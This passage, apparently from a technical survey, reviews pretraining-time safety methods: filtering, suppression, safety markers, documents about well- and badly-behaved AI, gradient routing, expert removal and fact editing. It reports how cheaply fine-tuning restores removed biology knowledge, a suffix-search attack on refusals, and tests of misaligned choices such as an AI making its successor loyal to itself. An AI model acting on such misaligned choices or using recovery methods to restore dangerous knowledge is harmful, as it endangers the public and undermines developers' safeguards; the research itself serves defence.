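If β is half of α, a hundred times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. A larger unfiltered model trains on more medical text, while a larger filtered model can learn medicine only from text the classifier missed and by inference from related subjects. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a great deal from the few medical passages left in the data.

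The figure of 7,000 applies to pretraining, and restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning takes far less training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. They counted the tokens of medical text that each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as models grew, which adds to the conflicting evidence on how model size affects unlearning.

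### Adding suppression to filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the text they removed. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the same kind of educational web text and kept the most medical quarter of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the medical text, usually at five times the current learning rate.

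Gradient ascent often damages general abilities when developers apply it to a finished model. When ascent steps are mixed into pretraining, the model keeps learning everything else from the ordinary steps between them, which may explain why the damage stays small. The method also requires separate running averages of past gradients for the two kinds of step. The 113-million-parameter model's loss on biology text rose by 25.6 with shared averages and by 0.57 with separate ones.

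The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

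At the largest size, suppression made the model about 20 times as slow to recover as document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stricter token filtering at this size to keep general ability comparable, so the results across sizes are not perfectly matched. The side damage was modest. The largest DETER model's loss on answers to biology questions was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone and 1.01 for token filtering. On other subjects, the increase was 0.16 for DETER and 0.03 for document filtering.

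All these amounts of training are tiny in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens equal 0.01% of the model's pretraining, and training on them would take less than two minutes on one GPU at the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 8B. Every model in the table reached the unfiltered model's loss during the test.

The two studies used different criteria for recovery, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 305 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models withstood. A model can lower its loss on medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs the relevant fact to answer a specific question. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the largest token-filtered model recovered its loss on articles with about a ninth of the training that the DETER model needed. Yet by the end of a longer attack, the two did about equally well on medical questions, and the DETER model still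 did worse than the document-filtered one. Suppression clearly makes document filtering more durable, but its advantage over token filtering may be smaller than it appears in the table.

### The case for keeping toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be easier to correct if it was trained on more toxic text. They pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the training text. They kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens, so the model with the most toxic text also trained on 28% more text than the model with none.

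Their argument concerns how a model represents concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j other than i.

Each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is separate from all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Suppose toxicity overlaps with a harmless concept, such as emphasis, by 0.8. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from emphasis. With an overlap of 0.4, the unintended change is 4 units. A better-separated concept is therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

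In a toy network that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement fell as Li and colleagues added more examples of them. The evidence for the OLMo models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that draws in information from earlier tokens. Making 25% of the pretraining text toxic raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. But classifiers reached high accuracy on more heads, and the correction uses only the heads where they are most accurate.

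That correction, activation steering, shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model writes, without changing its weights. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training text was 10% toxic. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hateful statements about minority groups, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

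| Steering | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% toxic text: toxicity | 10% toxic text: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the toxic text made the model worse. With weak steering, the model trained on it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The lowest toxicity score came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means 84% higher perplexity. On the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, weak steering gave a smaller advantage, with a toxicity of 20.1 against 24.8 for the clean model. Steering worked best with 10% toxic text, and toxicity rose again with larger shares.

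Including toxic text in the pretraining data also helped other correction methods, but unevenly. After preference training, the model pretrained with 10% toxic text had a toxicity score of 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the model pretrained on clean data. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3, a difference too small to justify adding the toxic text.

Li and colleagues measured the model immediately after the correction and did not test whether the correction survives further training. The choice of data also has a drawback when the weights are released, because anyone who runs the model without steering gets the version that scores 49.5.

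### Breadth and the strictness of filters

Longpre and colleagues found broader evidence for keeping varied text by removing one source at a time from the Pile, a collection of books, web pages, code, research papers and other material. Removing books, which made up only 7% of the text, lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%, while removing code and mathematics, which made up 19%, lowered them by 0.1%. Variety and relevance therefore mattered more than volume. Books and web pages also contributed most to toxic writing and to the ability to recognise it, so a developer who removes them to prevent toxic writing also loses some of that ability.

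Longpre and colleagues showed more directly that fine-tuning does not fully make up for text missing from pretraining. They pretrained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks from particular years. Even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period, scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test. The effect is small, but it appeared on all five tasks in models with 1.5 billion parameters and was mostly absent in those with 20 million.

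The best amount of filtering also depends on scale. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text. The best share to keep, as a percentage, follows

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

where C is the training compute in operations. At 10^20 operations the formula gives 4%, and at 10^23 it gives 22%. Of the shares tested, the best were 3% and 30% respectively. Larger models seem able to learn from varied text that would only distract a smaller one.

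The models behind this formula were trained with at most 6 × 10^21 operations, so the result for 10^23 is a prediction. The formula also applies to models trained at the best ratio of tokens to parameters. When the researchers kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. They measured the quality of the base models but did not test them after post-training, so the finding doesn't show how easy the models are to repair.

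A developer of a large model can follow this trend by loosening the general quality filter and still remove one dangerous subject, because a safety filter removes little text. The strictest filter in Deep Ignorance kept more than 90% of the documents, while the formula concerns whether to keep 4% or 22% of the text.

### Removing knowledge or governing its use

Filtering out a subject left a lasting gap in the model's knowledge, while adding toxic text made toxicity easier to control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the kinds of failure differ. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a model that has not read them cannot easily reconstruct it. A model needs no special information to insult someone, and the clean model that Li and colleagues trained scored 41.4 for toxicity before any correction, even though it had seen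 almost no toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this explanation on models that other researchers had pretrained on text with toxic and harmful content removed. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, unlike the models pretrained without text on a scientific subject.

A developer may also want a model to recognise a subject it knows little about, so that it can decline to answer. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusal after token filtering only requires a model to tell familiar from unfamiliar text. This would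 not work for toxicity, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. The filtered models' activations also did not clearly separate neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily permit questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence and similarly find that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for toxicity, the refusal of harmful requests or narrow scientific topics. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Such failures are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much text they removed. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

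The division between knowledge and behaviour remains a hypothesis. The studies behind it used different models, filters and tests, and none both removed a body of knowledge and corrected a habit in the same set of models. Developers can still use the division before pretraining by asking whether the model would need specific information to fail in a given way. If so, as with a method for making a weapon, filtering is the better choice. Otherwise, they have more reason to keep the text and train the model's response to it. Gradient masking and alignment pretraining are other options during pretraining.

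Some dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. For a model that users can reach only through the developer's own service, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the subject out of the pretraining data and supplying it from a database for trusted users. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This is the main weakness of filtering, but here it lets the developer control who has access to the knowledge. The developer has no such control if the model's weights are public, because anyone can supply the same documents.

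## Pretraining experiments that make the correction at different stages

Instead of removing text, a developer can teach the model how to treat it, either from the start of pretraining or later. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared early and late starts in models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In one test, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the training program put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from all the text, and a "good" marker at the start of a prompt then steered it towards less toxic text. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

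To test a late start, they took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and applied the correction only to the remaining text. In a test on personal information, such as email addresses, the score for unwanted content was 0.0013 with correction throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with correction from halfway and 0.0023 with correction only in the last tenth. Most corrections get far less than a tenth of pretraining. An earlier start also gave the model more corrected text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

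In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) marked text with plain sentences, such as a statement that the following post is not toxic. In models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered the chance of a toxic continuation by 61% on average, compared with 17% for replacing toxic text with harmless text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt did not include the instruction. One of their models showed a 60% reduction, compared with 38% for a published method that fine-tunes a finished model on harmless text. These two results come from separate papers with different baselines, and both rely on a commercial toxicity detector that its owner updates regularly.

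### Rephrased text, refusals and warning markers

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful text as well as marking it. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain the harm. It turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles on the same moral points. During training, they also inserted a warning marker at about 5% of the positions in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

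Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this text and gave them all safety training, after which every model carried out almost no harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on the harmless arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and the models again differed in how often they carried out harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests carried out after arithmetic training |
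|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model slightly less safe. Together with Li and colleagues' experiment with toxic forum posts, this result suggests that some exposure to bad text helps a model learn how to respond to it.

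Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the markers only during instruction tuning. After the arithmetic training, that model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model that had the markers in pretraining. The 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also includes rephrased text and refusals, so these may account for part of the gap.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

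*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when these interventions began. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the intervention text at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on safe documents. After pretraining, all the models had the same instruction tuning, followed by one pass through GSM8K.

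With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before and after instruction tuning. After the arithmetic training, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three points. The models that had the markers from the beginning also separated safe from harmful text most clearly in their internal activations, which probably makes the markers a more reliable guide for the search.

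The ranking of the models changed again under an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted this attack better than the others. With ordinary generation, the starting point made no noticeable difference. The best starting point therefore depends on how the model will generate text and which attacks matter most to the developer.

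An early start did not reduce general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, but scores differed more on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model with an immediate start scored 12.7%, compared with 5.8% for a start 60% of the way through pretraining and 6.0% for safe documents alone. The rephrased text probably preserved facts that were missing from the safe documents.

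As in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, models that started the interventions earlier also trained on more of the new text. The interventions covered all 600 billion tokens in one model and the last 240 billion in another. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so amount alone cannot explain the results. But the error ranges come from repeatedly sampling the models' answers, not from repeating the pretraining, so a small difference between two starting points could be due to chance.

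The experiment also provides little evidence on repairing harm that a model has already learned, because every delayed model trained only on safe documents before the correction began. A good result at 20% therefore doesn't mean that a developer can train on raw web text for the first 20% and correct the model afterwards with no downside.

### Adding documents about AI behaviour

A model's training text includes science fiction about hostile machines and research papers about deceptive AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose similar behaviour when it acts as an AI assistant. They used 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment score is the share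 of questions on which the model picks the bad action.

For each of 2,671 questions, they generated thousands of documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well or badly. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions. They then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The new documents added about 1% to the text.

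| Pretraining text | Misalignment, questions with documents | Misalignment, questions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit of the good examples extended to questions with no matching documents, while the small effect of the bad examples did not.

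All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples scored 9% and the ordinary one 34%. Post-training narrowed the gap from 36 percentage points to 25, so most of the effect remained. The model with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, which again resembles Li and colleagues' result with toxic text.

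Tice and colleagues also added the good examples later. They trained one model on 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only. Another finished midtraining without them and then trained on a further billion tokens, half of which were good examples. Later additions changed the base models most. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout scored 13.2%, and the one trained on the extra billion tokens scored 15.2% with only about a tenth as many good examples.

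This makes the late version far cheaper. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per hour. At the same efficiency, training on a billion tokens would take about 36 GPU-hours and cost less than $100, plus the cost of writing the documents and repeating the post-training. The new documents, added at the end, made up only about 0.1% of the text the model had seen.

The side effects were modest. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% in either version that added them late. Each condition had only one pretraining run, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

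The comparison with post-training is less informative than it looks. The safety examples in post-training were mainly about misuse, such as requests for toxic text, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Post-training aimed at those failures might do much better than 34%. The questions are also simple. A model that picks the good action from a list may not take it during a long task with real tools, and these models were too weak to be tested on one.

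### Routing knowledge to chosen weights

If a developer expects to remove a subject later, the training program can store it in a known part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Ordinary training calculates how the loss L depends on the output v of one unit by adding up its effects through every later unit u that uses v. Gradient routing multiplies each of these effects by a number α, which the developer can set differently for each piece of text:

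∂L/∂v = Σ α × ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, while an α of 0 blocks the learning signal along its connection. If a unit would receive a signal of 0.6 along one connection and 0.3 along another, blocking the first leaves 0.3. The forward pass does not change, so the prediction still uses the whole network.

To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. They add new units to some layers of an untrained model.
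2. They train the model on all the text. On tokens that belong to the unwanted subject, they weaken, block or reverse learning in the original units of those layers, so the new units learn most of the subject.
3. They delete the new units and briefly fine-tune the model on text they want it to keep, to repair the damage from the deletion.

The method can also capture related text that nobody labelled. In a model of 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part of the network contains something useful for a subject, it also helps predict unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less for other weights to learn.

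One experiment tested removing the subject of forests and trees from a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned them. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled ones. With complete labels, filtering was the most durable method when the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

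The separation was rough in a virology test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved units raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology documents. This removed most of the increase, leaving the loss 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion.

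### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the method to reduce this damage. Blocking a signal partway through the network also distorts what earlier layers learn, so the new version, selective gradient masking, calculates every signal normally and then cancels the updates to weights that should not change. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats the text in three ways.

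| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | In use | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | In use | All weights |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero at the end does less harm.

Labels for pretraining text are usually imperfect. Shilov and colleagues note that the Deep Ignorance classifier found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. To measure the effect of missed documents, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories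 and 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, only about 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas with filtering, the model learns from all the text that the filter misses.

Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering with perfect labels gave the best result. Selective masking came close to it on Spanish but did slightly worse on English.

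In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking against two filters, a weak one that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. But the masked model needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability as an unfiltered one, while the filters freed compute for other subjects.

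They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The Wikipedia text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery after masking took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training. The effect of masking lasted seven times as long as that of the later repair, but no longer than that of a strict filter. Masking has the advantage that the model can still learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Some of the durability of masking may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since weaker models take longer to recover.

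*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects. It adds a small module for each subject to every layer and uses labels to determine which module learns from each text. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users, so one training run replaces several runs with different filters.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Gradient routing and selective masking begin with an untrained model, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, many small networks, called experts, replace one of the large components in each layer. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models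 used in the paper, has 256 experts in every layer and selects 8 for each token.

The method, REX, finds the experts that the router selects more often for dangerous text than for general text. It copies eight of these in each layer and weakens the originals. During further training, dangerous text changes only the copies, while general text cannot use them and changes only the original experts. A penalty also trains the router to send dangerous text to the copies and other text away from them. The developer then deletes the copies.

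Deletion alone lowered Qwen's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the remaining weights, which lowered it to 32.4%. Putting the copies back raised the score to 80.8%, so a developer could keep a full version for trusted users.

They tested durability by training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data that excluded the life sciences. The developer can put the copies back for this training, so that they absorb much of what the model relearns, and then delete them. The table compares this approach with training after the copies are deleted, and with RMU alone.

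| Biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| RMU, before further training | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| REX, before further training | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, after training without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, after training with the copies | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

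Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, which applies to a developer's own post-training. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the row above is a better guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it. In that row, training on harmless instruction data restored between half and two thirds of the lost score. REX still lasted better than RMU, but this test did not include training on dangerous text, which would probably restore the knowledge faster. Much less came back in cybersecurity, where the three models scored 34% or less after training with the copies.

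REX also reduces general knowledge. Deleting the copies from Qwen's final biology version lowered its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by less than 3 points. The full procedure lowered the score by 5.2 points from the original model, while RMU alone did not change it. Most of the loss was in biology and health, where useful and dangerous knowledge are hardest to separate.

### What the developer must know beforehand

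The methods that mark or rewrite pretraining text require a classifier that can recognise the failure before training begins. Gradient routing and selective masking require the developer to choose which subject to assign to the reserved weights. They tolerate incomplete labels because knowledge from unlabelled text on the same subject tends to end up in the same weights, but this does not help with a subject that nobody thought to label. If a developer discovers the problem only after pretraining, the reserved weights will contain knowledge of a different subject.

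With REX, a developer can wait until after pretraining to decide what to correct. But they still need a collection of text on the unwanted subject. This is easier to assemble for virology than for a habit such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which no set of web pages covers. Cloud and colleagues used routing to separate two behaviours, but in a simple game where an agent moved towards one of two kinds of square. They had to identify both behaviours in advance, although they needed labels for only a small share of the games.

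A developer needs a less exact forecast to write the kind of documents that Tice and colleagues added. The developer has to describe good conduct in many situations, but the model also improved on questions without matching documents, which suggests that a model can apply those examples more widely. However, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

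## Tests of whether a fact can be located and edited

With gradient routing, researchers choose before training where in the network a subject will be stored. In a model trained the ordinary way, they have to look for a fact afterwards. The best-known editing methods came from that search. They are based on the assumption that a fact is stored in a few middle layers, and they replace it by making a small, calculated change to the weights there. The change works, at least for the sentence being edited, but the assumption about location is less well supported.

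### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find which of a model's internal states carry a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the internal state (the list of numbers) at every token and layer.
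2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the numbers for "The Space Needle" hides the subject, and the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher overwrites one state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point runs as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information the model needed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where that information passes.

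Meng and colleagues drew this map for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also mattered, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The importance of the subject's last token was a new finding, and it held in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the layers differed.

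In each layer, attention draws on earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Restoring the output of feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single block usually made almost no difference. Their results therefore locate recall only to within about a fifth of the network's depth, and that is an average over many facts.

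They also tested whether recall depends on the feed-forward blocks. They restored a state as before but held the later feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped recall, while restoring states in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such contrast. Recall evidently depends on the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

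### A layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward block contains two tables of weights. The first turns the token's state, which is a list of numbers, into a longer list, and a nonlinear function adjusts each entry. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron, and GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer. The second table, W, turns the longer list into a list of the original length, which the block adds to the token's state.

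Meng and colleagues treat the longer list as a key, k, and the block's output as a value, v, so that

v = Wk.

On this view, the last token of "Space Needle" produces a key that retrieves what the model has learned about the building, and attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. A further conjecture is that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact.

A table of this kind can store only a limited number of pairs exactly. If each key has two entries, W can store two pairs exactly, provided the keys point in different directions. A third pair will usually conflict with them, and W can then only approximate all three. A model that has learned from trillions of tokens has far more associations than a layer has neurons, so its keys must overlap.

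### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, inserts a new pair into W while disturbing the stored pairs as little as possible. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error of WK − V. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

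WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

The matrix C is the key covariance, which records how heavily the stored keys use each direction. (It is uncentred, so nobody subtracts the average key first.)

The edited matrix W′ should minimise the same error but must also satisfy W′k = v exactly, where k is now the subject's key and v the wanted output. The standard method for such a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

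W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V and leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Applying both sides to k, and requiring the result to be v, fixes the last unknown:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The factor C⁻¹k turns the change away from directions that are common among the stored keys. Because V has dropped out, the editor needs only an estimate of C, not a list of what the layer stores. Meng and colleagues calculate this estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.

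They obtain k by averaging the key at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. To find v, they search for a block output that makes the model predict the new answer, without changing any weights. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for a prompt such as "Space Needle is a" close to the originals. The model computes the key before it processes the rest of the sentence, so it retrieves the new value whether the question is about the Space Needle's city, height or architect. The value therefore has to preserve all the model's other information about the building.

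The edit also works in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, so a developer who wants to change both must make two edits. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have two entries each and W is the identity matrix, so the layer maps every key to itself. Let C be diag(4, 1), as it would be if the layer stored the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The subject's key is k = (1, 1), and the desired output is v = (1, 2).

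Before the edit, Wk = (1, 1), so v − Wk = (0, 1). The tilted key C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Therefore Λ = (0, 1) / 1.25 = (0, 0.8), and the change to W is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).

The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.8). It turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), so the edit succeeds. But the unrelated key (1, 0), which used to give (1, 0), now gives (1, 0.2).

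A more careful calculation could not have avoided the damage. Any change with the second row (a, 1 − a) produces the wanted output. The total squared error on the five stored keys is then 4a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.2, the value ROME used. Because the new key overlaps with both stored keys, any edit that produces the wanted output must introduce an error in the output for at least one of them.

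### Editing many facts with MEMIT

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues also published in 2022, inserts thousands of facts in one pass and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. With K₁ for the new keys, R for the differences between the wanted and current outputs, and K₀ for the keys to preserve, the change to a single layer is

RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

ROME requires the exact new output, while this formula balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the example, it would change the second row by about (0.11, 0.44). The edited key would then give (1, 1.56), a little over half of the intended change, and the damage to (1, 0) would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Giving the new facts more weight would bring the output closer to (1, 2) but increase the damage.

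### Confining the change with AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this trade-off with a restriction that allows changes only in directions the preserved keys do not use, known as the null space of those keys. The method finds these directions from K₀K₀ᵀ and uses them to build a projection matrix P. Multiplying a proposed change by P removes the parts that would act on preserved keys. The method then looks for the edit among the changes that remain.

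If (1, 0) is the only key to preserve in the example, the one free direction is (0, 1). The second row of the change must then have the form (0, b), and b must be 1 for the edit to succeed, so the change has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It turns (1, 1) into (1, 2) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged.

| Method | Second row of the change | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
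| No edit | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 2) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 1.8) |
| MEMIT, equal weights | (0.11, 0.44) | (1, 1.56) | (1, 0.11) | (0, 1.44) |
| AlphaEdit, preserving (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

The last column shows that AlphaEdit does the most damage to (0, 1), which is not one of the preserved keys. If the developer adds (0, 1) to the preserved keys, no free direction remains, so the method cannot make the edit.

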